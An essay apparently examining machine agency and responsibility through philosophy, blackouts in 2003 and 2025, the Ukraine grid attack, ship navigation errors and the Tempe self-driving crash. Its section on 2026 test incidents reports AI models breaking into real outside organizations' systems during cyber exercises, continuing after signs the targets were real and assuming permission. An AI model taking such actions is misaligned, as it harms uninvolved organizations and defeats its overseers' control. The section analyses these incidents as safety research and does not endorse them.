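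Floridi and Sanders (2004) take a more permissive approach in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They look for three properties: interactivity (the system changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomy (it can change state without one) and adaptability (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether a system has these depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. A basic thermostat is only interactive. One that switches itself on at seven each morning is also autonomous, and one that learns its owner's habits is adaptable too, at least to an observer who sees only what times the heating comes on. An engineer who reads its code might see a fixed rule for learning, and so not consider it adaptable.

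Computer scientists have also long called very simple systems agents. Lassiter and Bent describe "reactive" agents, which respond to their surroundings through condition-action rules and have no internal model of the world. "Deliberative" agents have such a model and reason with it. Both the thermostat and the alarm program could count as reactive agents.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Grid alarm program | Heating controller after training |
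|---|---|---|---|
| Would adapt if its effects changed (Kenton and colleagues) | No, but its designers would | No, but its programmers would | No, but retraining would change it |
| Four characteristics (Chan and colleagues) | Direct impact and a simple objective | Low on all four | Direct impact, an objective and an unspecified method, possibly with planning |
| Interactive, autonomous and adaptable (Floridi and Sanders) | Interactive only | Interactive, and autonomous if it runs checks on a timer | The same as the alarm program, unless it keeps learning |
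| Type of architecture (Lassiter and Bent) | Reactive | Reactive | Deliberative only if it has a model of the building and reasons with it |

The first row is the most useful for preventing harm because it shows where changing incentives would work. A fine might influence a thermostat's manufacturer, for example, but not the thermostat. The second row helps in judging how much chance a person has to step in before the system does damage.

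### Can a machine be a moral agent?

Floridi and Sanders go further and argue that artificial agents can be moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility, which they call "mind-less morality". An observer sets a threshold on the features of interest. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold were that no room may fall below 10°C, the heating controller would be evil if it let one room get colder to save energy.

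This separates whether a system behaves badly from who is to blame. Floridi and Sanders think it also works for animals and organizations, and they accept that it counts many more things as moral agents. But it is not obvious what the moral vocabulary adds. An engineer who found that the controller had let a room freeze would fix the controller whether or not anyone called it evil.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It also examines whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its original designer would no longer be responsible for it.

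In *Computer Systems* (2011), a reprint of an earlier article, the philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that computers are moral entities but "not, alone, moral agents". In her view, they lack the mental states behind human action, particularly the intention to act that comes from an agent's freedom. But they are not morally neutral, and they differ from rocks and rivers because people create them on purpose and build purposes into them. When someone acts with a computer, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute, and all three deserve moral scrutiny.

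Volkswagen's diesel cars show why the machine deserves some of this scrutiny. Their software detected when a car was being tested and reduced its emissions only then. The software had no intention of deceiving anyone, but an investigator who ignored it would have missed how the fraud worked. An instrument can also shape what people do without any deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by how they order results.

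Johnson is also wary of describing AI as autonomous. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) argue that such talk encourages "sociotechnical blindness", in which people overlook the human decisions behind AI systems and imagine that the systems became what they are by themselves. They maintain that the people who design computer systems control how those systems behave.

Chan and colleagues share the worry about hiding human choices but draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that designers don't fully control systems that learn, and that people who rule out machine agency in advance won't notice when they are handing control to machines. They also distinguish agency from bugs, since a system may do what its designers trained it to do but in a way nobody anticipated. They don't think calling a system an agent excuses anyone, because an employer can be liable for negligently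 hiring someone who then causes harm.

Johnson and Verdicchio's claim about control is convincing for the alarm program, whose programmers wrote each of its rules. It is harder to defend for the heating controller. Its engineers chose the score, the training and the decision to install it, but they may be unable to predict what it will do on a cold morning, which is a reason to look closely at the choices they did make. Anyone investigating the cold office needs to know both that the engineers relied on one sensor and that the controller learned to get good readings from it while the office stayed cold.

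### Does agency depend on the observer?

The thermostat example showed that we need to choose a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that three other requirements for agency also depend on such a choice. An agent needs a boundary, but the boundary of a person holding a stick could include the stick or leave it out. An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird seems to be the source of its flapping in a way that a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall, but the answer depends on which causes the observer includes. Finally, an agent must adapt. A program that always responds to the same input in the same way counts as adaptive if it only has to change its output when the input changes, but not if it has to change its rules.

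Kenton and colleagues accept that a version of this applies to their own test. If the person modelling the mouse leaves out the cheese, the mouse will seem to be pursuing a position on the floor.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system, and therefore not an objective feature of anything. It instead proposes three ordered classes of information processing and argues that genuine agency arises only in systems capable of the highest.

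A judgment can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective once the frame is fixed. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both can be measured. Similarly, people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent can agree that it won't respond if its heater starts cooling the room. The danger is that someone may choose a frame for convenience. For example, a manufacturer that wants to avoid blame could draw the boundary around the trained controller and leave out the training.

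### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have also tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott and colleagues propose testing how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is optimizing for the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise several problems for this. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching hard. Even when there is cheese, the mouse might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. With two mice, each one's best move can depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measurements show only how well a formal model fits a system.

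Their point about the mouse's exact goal matters in practice. The CoinRun program described earlier seemed to be pursuing the coin until researchers moved it. That experiment distinguished between two possible goals, but no experiment can rule out all the others. Still, an engineer deciding whether to trust a system may need to rule out only the dangerous goals.

Another difficulty is that a system may fail because it lacks ability, not because it isn't pursuing the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it as follows:

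goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first test how accurately it can estimate the height of a single block, and use the results to simulate how tall its towers would be if it always worked that carefully. Suppose that choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

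Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below the maximum of 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only a little. Those models are now old, but the results still show that a model can have an ability and not fully use it.

A working thermostat would score close to 1 on this measure, higher than many language models, because it uses all the ability it has. A high score therefore doesn't make something an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

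Other researchers look inside the system. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition of agency, based on Kenton and colleagues' work, that requires a system to be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system does this, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with "probes", small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity.

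Researchers had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid of squares to a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. From behaviour alone, it would be hard to tell whether the model had a weak goal of collecting keys or was just distracted.

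The probes found a rough internal map of the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Plans several moves long could also be recovered, mostly from the model's internal activity before it reasoned about its next step. After that reasoning, the activity was more about the next move. These results are better evidence of planning than a successful route would be, but they come from one fairly small model in a toy world, and the probes did not show why the key attracted it.

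### The 2026 test incidents

Current general-purpose agents make the classification harder. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and they did. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

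The models can seem like misdirected instruments, such as a drill that goes through a wall and hits a water pipe. The testers wanted the models to attack something, and the models did. In July, Anthropic similarly described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the simulation.

In September, the company withdrew that explanation after experiments that resemble Kenton and colleagues' test. Researchers reran the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from points in its record and changed the evidence the model saw. Just before the model committed to a harmful plan, clearer signs that the systems were real raised the share of reruns in which its output described them as real or possibly real from about 11% to 88%. But with or without the clearer signs, it kept acting outside the test environment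 in about 45% of reruns. It stopped following the original plan only when told bluntly that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

These results make it hard to call Mythos 5 just an instrument. During the incident, it kept trying new methods when earlier ones failed, so its behaviour depended on what would advance the task. It was much less sensitive to how its actions might harm outsiders. In this respect it resembles the delivery robot that ruins a flower bed because only time counts, except that Mythos 5 could describe the possible harm.

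Whether it was a *reckless* agent is less clear. Anthropic uses "recklessness" for a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm. In the ordinary sense, a reckless person also knows about the risk, and the evidence on what Mythos 5 knew is mixed. When researchers showed separate copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment for only about 1%. When researchers paused the record and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, the model acknowledged that they might up to 88% of the time soon after it had committed to the plan, but much less often later. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

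Some of Mythos 5's behaviour looks more like habit than recklessness or calculation. Psychologists contrast goal-directed actions, which people choose for their outcomes, with habits, which are much less sensitive to outcomes. When researchers reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. When it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The model seems to have carried on partly because it had already started, which neither "instrument" nor "agent" describes very well.

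The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a copy, and stopped when it realized its mistake. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack in reruns.

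On balance, "agent" best describes how these models pursued their tasks, and "reckless" fairly describes what Mythos 5 did, though not necessarily what it knew. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, but it was assessing its own products and relied heavily on language models to classify the results. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

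The wrong network settings and the missing instructions still matter even if we call the models agents. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation isn't always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorized actions. In cases like that, the outcome depends more on how the model behaves. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

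## Power grid failures: software faults, automatic protection and attacks

The machines involved in the blackouts of 2003 and 2025 were much simpler than Mythos 5. The grid systems described in this section are all instruments. Engineers wrote their programs and chose their settings, and none of the systems learned its behaviour from data.

### What automation does on a grid

Power stations have to generate electricity at the moment people use it, and nobody could watch thousands of generators and lines at once, so grid operators depend on automation. Sensors send readings to a control room every few seconds, and an alarm program alerts operators when a reading passes a limit or a switch changes position. A state estimator combines the readings with a mathematical model of the network to estimate voltages and power flows throughout it. Other software uses these estimates to check whether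 the grid could survive losing any one line or generator, the usual standard for safe operation. Voltage regulators adjust generators to keep voltages within limits. Protective relays disconnect a line or generator when their measurements cross a set threshold, often in a fraction of a second and without anyone's approval.

### North America, 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the blackout affected 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

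The trouble started in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. For almost an hour and a half, the company's operators were wrong about the state of their grid.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland shuts down | Operators know about it, but nobody checks whether the grid could survive another loss |
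| 14:14 | Voltages are already falling | The alarm program stops working, and the operators don't realize |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm. A neighbouring utility calls at 14:32, but the operators have seen nothing |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails at 44% of its rated load | No alarm |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails at 88% | No alarm |
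| From 15:39 | Smaller lines start to fail, eventually cutting off about 600 MW around Akron | Customers and power stations call to report problems |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails for good at 93% of its emergency rating | At 15:42, an operator tells the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating" |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the cascade begins | Nobody has declared an emergency |

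FirstEnergy's analysis suggests that the alarm program got stuck while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41, the server running the program failed. The software moved automatically to a backup server, as designed, but the program was still stuck, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the computer staff to both failures, and by 15:08 they had restarted the main server and confirmed that its programs were running. The alarms were still not working, but the computer staff didn't ask the operators about them.

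The rest of the monitoring system kept collecting accurate data and sending it to other companies. But FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn operators that the alarm program itself had failed, so an absence of alarms could mean either that the grid was healthy or that the program had stopped working. When the neighbouring utility called again at 15:19 to confirm the 14:27 event, FirstEnergy's operator answered that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem.

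The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability in the region, could have provided a second check. Its state estimator had given a bad result at about 12:15 because the model included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes and fixed the error, but forgot to switch the timer back on before going to lunch. After colleagues noticed, the estimator failed again because the model had the wrong status for another line. It was not fully back in operation until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

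Overgrown trees caused all three large line failures between 15:05 and 15:41. Each tree contact created a real short circuit, so the relays correctly disconnected the lines. But the power then flowed through the remaining lines and overloaded them.

Sammis–Star was different, because it had no short circuit. The most common type of line relay divides the voltage on a line by the current:

apparent impedance = voltage / current

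Some relays divide a line's voltage by its current to detect faults. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result usually indicates a fault. Suppose a relay disconnects its line when the result falls below 100 ohms. At 200,000 volts and 1,000 amps, the result is 200 ohms, and the line stays in service. If other lines fail and this one has to carry 2,000 amps at 180,000 volts, the result is 90 ohms. The relay then disconnects a line that has no fault, when it is most needed. A relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line in this way when its voltage was low and its load was above 120% of its rating.

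Many other relays then did the same. The cascade developed slowly for about four and a half minutes, until a wave of disconnections crossed Ohio and Michigan. Power surged around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario to customers still connected in Michigan and Ohio, and more relays reacted to the surge. By 16:10:45, the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid without enough generation. Automatic systems disconnected customers to bring demand back in line with supply, cutting more than 10,000 MW of demand in New York, but the area broke into smaller islands and most of them collapsed. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

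The Task Force concluded that the line relays had operated as their owners designed and set them. It was more critical of the protection on generators. Some units shut down in conditions that didn't justify it, and many had settings that didn't fit the plans for disconnecting customers, so they shut down when the islands most needed their power. For about 40% of the generators that went offline, investigators got no useful information about the cause, so this part of the explanation will never be complete.

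The alarm program was therefore the main software failure, but it is hard to say how much of the blackout it caused. Investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have prevented the cascade. That was an hour after the first large line failure, and industry rules gave operators 30 minutes to make the grid safe again. With working alarms, they would have had a reasonable chance of preventing the cascade. But they had no training for an emergency like this and no automatic system for disconnecting customers when voltage fell, so they might have recognized the problem and still done too little.

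The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's standards body, held people and organizations responsible. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) says that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". Blaming the alarm program would be equally unhelpful. FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the program had failed before, though not in this way, and the company had already decided to replace the whole monitoring system.

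Physical faults can still start a chain of overloads. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes one case in *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). A broken wire put a major line out of service, and a couple of minutes later an unexpected fall in generation led to growing overloads elsewhere.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal had a different mechanism and left operators much less time. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, both countries lost all their demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that at least seven people died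 from indirect consequences, including three poisoned by carbon monoxide from emergency generators.

This time voltages were too high, whereas in 2003 they had been too low. Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies reactive power, so voltages tend to rise when lines carry less. Excessive voltage can damage insulation, so generators have relays that disconnect them when the voltage gets too high. But if a generator was absorbing reactive power, disconnecting it raises the voltage for all the others.

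ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) reports that power swung back and forth across the grid twice in the half hour before the blackout. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These steps also left some lines more lightly loaded and raised voltages, though still within the permitted range.

From 12:32, several changes came together. Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones by another 208 MW. Rooftop solar panels started to disconnect because of the high voltage. Then the relays on larger equipment began to act:

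- At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, removing 355 MW of generation.
- At 12:33:16, 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz.
- By 12:33:18, another 928 MW had gone across several provinces.

These three losses totaled 2,010 MW over about 21 seconds, or about 8% of Spanish demand. Each one raised the voltage and led to more disconnections. The grids of Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronization with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19, and the last connection to France was gone by 12:33:24.

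Several weaknesses had left the grid unable to hold its voltage down. Spanish rules had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A solar plant that absorbed 20 units while generating 100 MW, for example, would absorb only 10 if its output fell to 50 MW, even if the voltage was rising and the grid needed it to absorb more. Conventional power stations can respond to voltage directly, but several large ones reached the required level less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty for falling short.

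Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. They had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when voltages were briefly low. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest. According to a presentation by Bialek (2026), the rise in voltage was not unexpected. Bialek also lists built-in delays in the transformers that adjust voltage. These delays are meant to prevent unnecessary switching and are usually harmless.

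The voltage limits also left very little room for error. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) network to reach 435 kV, while neighbouring Portugal had a limit of 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the grid could be within its permitted range and almost at the voltage at which generators were allowed to disconnect. The panel also found that some generators had relays set to disconnect them earlier than the rules allowed.

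Automatic systems in Spain and Portugal disconnected customers as designed, but they were built to handle a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Disconnecting customers does not correct high voltage and may raise it further by reducing the load on the lines. The panel's simulations indicated that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Additional heavy spinning generators, which resist sudden changes in frequency, would not have kept the two countries synchronized with the rest of Europe.

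| Blackout | Equipment | What it did | Did it work as specified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Alarm program | Stopped without warning | No |
| 2003 | Line relays | Disconnected overloaded lines that had no short circuit | Yes |
| 2003 | Generator relays | Shut down many units early | Often as set, but with poorly coordinated settings |
| 2025 | Wind and solar plants | Absorbed less reactive power as their output fell | Yes, under Spanish rules |
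| 2025 | Several conventional power stations | Absorbed too little reactive power | No, unless they had exemptions |
| 2025 | Relays at some generators | Disconnected them below the required voltage | As set, but the settings broke the rules |
| 2025 | Automatic disconnection of customers | Reduced demand | Yes, but for a different kind of emergency |

Whether a relay has failed can depend on whose requirements it is judged by. A relay that disconnects a solar plant at the voltage its owner chose has worked as the owner intended, even if grid rules required the plant to stay connected. The relay needs no repair, and testing it against its own settings would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, someone has to compare its settings with the rules and with the settings at other plants. The panel recommended that grid operators do this. It also recommended that they automate control of the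 shunt reactors, one of the tasks that people had done too slowly.

The panel found no single cause and left the question of liability to the national authorities. Wind and solar plants had come under suspicion early. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, they were one of several interacting factors that contributed, and the conventional power stations made the situation worse.

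### Accident or attack?

After both blackouts, people suspected an attack. Four days after the 2003 blackout, a media outlet published a statement attributed to al-Qaeda that claimed responsibility and said its members had hit two power stations. An FBI official told Congress that the claim appeared to be "no more than wishful thinking". The Blaster computer worm had also been spreading the week of the blackout. The Task Force found no sign of sabotage at any power station and no significant effect from worms or viruses. It did have evidence for another explanation, contact between power lines and trees. Investigators found the remains of trees at all three sites, and a tree-trimming crew had seen one of the contacts happen.

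Spain's grid operator quickly ruled out a cyberattack as the cause of the 2025 Iberian blackout, while a national court opened a case the day after the blackout, according to an early analysis by FAU (2025), a German university. The operator's denial was weak evidence, since it came early and from a company whose own systems were in question. The Spanish government's investigation in June was stronger evidence. It analysed hundreds of gigabytes of data and ruled out an attack on the operator, the control centres and the power plants, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. In October, the chair of ENTSO-E's board told reporters that nothing in its findings pointed to a cyberattack (Insurance Journal, 2025). The expert panel's final account explains the collapse without an attacker.

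On 23 December 2015, intruders deliberately caused a blackout in Ukraine. They gained remote access to three regional electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. A team from several US agencies interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organizations. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes their findings in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

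The evidence of intent came mainly from the pattern of events. The attacks on the three companies took place within 30 minutes of one another, which would be very unlikely for three separate faults. People outside the companies had operated the switches. The attackers had started studying one company's systems about six months earlier, according to *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. The US team judged that they also tried to hinder recovery. This is the strongest evidence of what they wanted, because an intruder who caused a blackout by mistake while stealing data would have no reason to prolong it.

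All three companies reported infections with the same malware, but the team didn't know whether it had contributed to the blackout. The team also couldn't examine the technical evidence independently, so it relied on interviews and documents that supported one another. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services soon after the attack, as SANS and E-ISAC noted in their joint analysis, and CISA updated its account in 2021 to attribute the attack to Russian state actors. The signs of planning would show intent even if nobody had identified the attackers.

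A second attack on Ukraine's grid followed in December 2016. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, treats the two attacks as proof that hostile states can and will target civilian power supplies.

The switches in 2015 opened on command, as they would have for the companies' own staff, and the attack was misuse because of who gave the commands and why. It did much less harm than either accident, although the 225,000 customers affected represent more than 225,000 people, because a customer can be a household or a factory. Whether manual control makes a grid safer depends on how much time people have to use it. In 2015, the companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation, an option that a more heavily automated grid might not have. In Spain, reliance on manual switching contributed to the blackout because the voltage rose faster than operators could connect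 the reactors.

### Learned models and data centres

Of the failures in this history, the silent alarm failure of 2003 applies most directly to machine learning. Suppose a grid company used a learned model to choose which alarms to show its operators. If the model stopped, alarms would stop appearing, as they did at FirstEnergy. A separate program could detect this by checking that the model was still running. But a learned model can also keep running and rank a serious alarm as unimportant because nothing similar appeared in its training data. Operators would still see other alarms, so they would have even less reason to suspect a problem. MISO's state estimator at least gave a sign that something was wrong, because its results no longer matched the measurements. A learned model might give no such sign unless engineers added a similar check.

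Both blackouts also involved many devices reacting to the same conditions in similar ways. Thousands of learned controllers could do the same if one manufacturer trained them all on the same data. Each might perform well in tests and still help bring down a grid when they all responded at once. Testing them together, under both normal and unusual voltages, would be more informative than testing each alone.

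The comparison is weaker for finding and fixing the cause. An engineer can look up a relay's setting, calculate when it will act and change the number. Investigators might have to rerun a learned controller under many conditions to find out when it would disconnect a plant, and retraining it to fix one response could alter others. The 2003 and 2025 investigations each took months, even though the equipment followed known rules.

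Data centres could disrupt a power grid even if no AI is used to run it. They use large amounts of power and contain equipment that is sensitive to voltage. In 2003, falling voltages in Ohio led large industrial customers with sensitive equipment to disconnect automatically. Losing some demand can help when lines are overloaded, but if several large data centres switched to backup power during a brief dip in voltage, the grid would suddenly have too much generation, and its more lightly loaded lines would push the voltage up. Each data centre would be protecting its own servers, as each generator in Spain protected its own equipment. The European panel recommended requiring small solar installations to stay connected through short periods of high voltage. Grid operators could ask large data centres to stay connected through short disturbances too.

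## Navigation errors: ships, self-driving cars and false satellite signals

In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators were misled because their alarms had stopped working. A navigation system can mislead people while it is still running, by showing a wrong position or failing to recognize what is on the road ahead. The ships in this section relied on ordinary automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote. The self-driving car used both ordinary automation and machine learning.

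### The Royal Majesty, 1995

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its officers thought they were in a shipping lane some 17 nautical miles (31 km) away. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The error began with a loose cable, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

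The cable connected the ship's GPS receiver, which calculates a position from satellite signals, to its antenna. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the connection started to fail. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as the ship's owner had configured it to do. Dead reckoning estimates a position from the last known one, using the ship's heading and speed. Here it did not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

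The receiver gave some signs of the change. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, then displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. It also marked its data as invalid and closed a switch that could have set off a louder alarm, but nobody had connected an alarm to it.

The autopilot ignored the invalid mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had assumed that any device identifying itself as a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions, or blanks if it had none. But Raytheon, which made the receiver, had designed it to identify itself as GPS in both modes. The two companies had interpreted the same industry standard differently, so the devices together steered the ship off course even though each worked as its maker intended.

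The autopilot also had an alarm for bad positions, but the alarm could not detect this error. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded the alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Suppose a ship steers due north at 14 knots while wind and current push it west at half a knot, roughly the *Royal Majesty*'s average drift. After an hour, it is 14 nautical miles north of its starting point and over 900 metres too far west. The autopilot's estimate leaves out the drift, and so does the receiver's position if the receiver is also using dead reckoning with the same compass and speed readings. The two positions agree almost exactly, so the alarm doesn't sound.

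The NTSB says the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours. That is about the length of the whole voyage, and the ship's records put the first loss of signal about 33 and a half hours before the grounding. In that time, the officers had many chances to notice:

- **A second navigation system:** Loran-C, which used radio stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. But the ship must have been much further off course by then, and the investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.
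- **The chart:** Officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver.
- **The first buoy:** The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane. Glare from the sunset kept him from identifying it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck.
- **The lookouts:** They reported a yellow light, then high red lights that turned out to be on Nantucket, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing.
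- **The depth alarm:** Someone had left it at the setting for use in port, which made it useless. At its normal setting, it might have given up to 40 minutes' warning.

The second officer also told the ship's master that he had seen the next buoy when he hadn't. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

### Why the crew trusted it

The officers had reason to trust the system, which had been reliable for about three and a half years. Earlier GPS problems had been obvious because the map on the radar display jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded, so the officers came to treat the lack of an alarm as a sign that the GPS was working. Psychologists call this a "primary/backup inversion", in which people rely on a backup warning and stop checking the main indicator, here the small "DR" on the receiver.

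The investigators also cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. A person who no longer steers has little to do except watch equipment that nearly always works. STN Atlas warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in monitoring a system that worked perfectly.

Overtrust explains the chief officer's mistake better than the second officer's. The chief officer saw a buoy about when and where the display had led him to expect one. People told the second officer about lights and water that didn't belong in the shipping lane, and he misled the master. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, but it also included the second officer's inaction, the owner's failure to train its officers properly and flaws in the system's design.

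A similar fault nearly caused a grounding 27 years later. In May 2022, the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* came within 200 metres of a reef in Australia's Great Barrier Reef after one of its three GPS units started giving false positions. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* reports that Australian investigators suspected a faulty antenna. Despite the other two units, the false position appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and the ship's tracking system, so comparing those displays would not have revealed the error.

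### The Tempe crash, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system used laser scanning (lidar), radar and cameras to detect objects, classify them and predict where they would go. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

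The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | The system's classification | Its prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
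| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system recognizes an emergency but holds off braking |
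| 0.2 | Bicycle | A warning sounds and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but whenever the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of how she had been moving. If someone has walked three metres towards a car's lane in two seconds, a system can use that record to predict that they will soon be in the lane. Without it, the system temporarily treats them as a stationary object. According to the NTSB, Uber's design also took no account of pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

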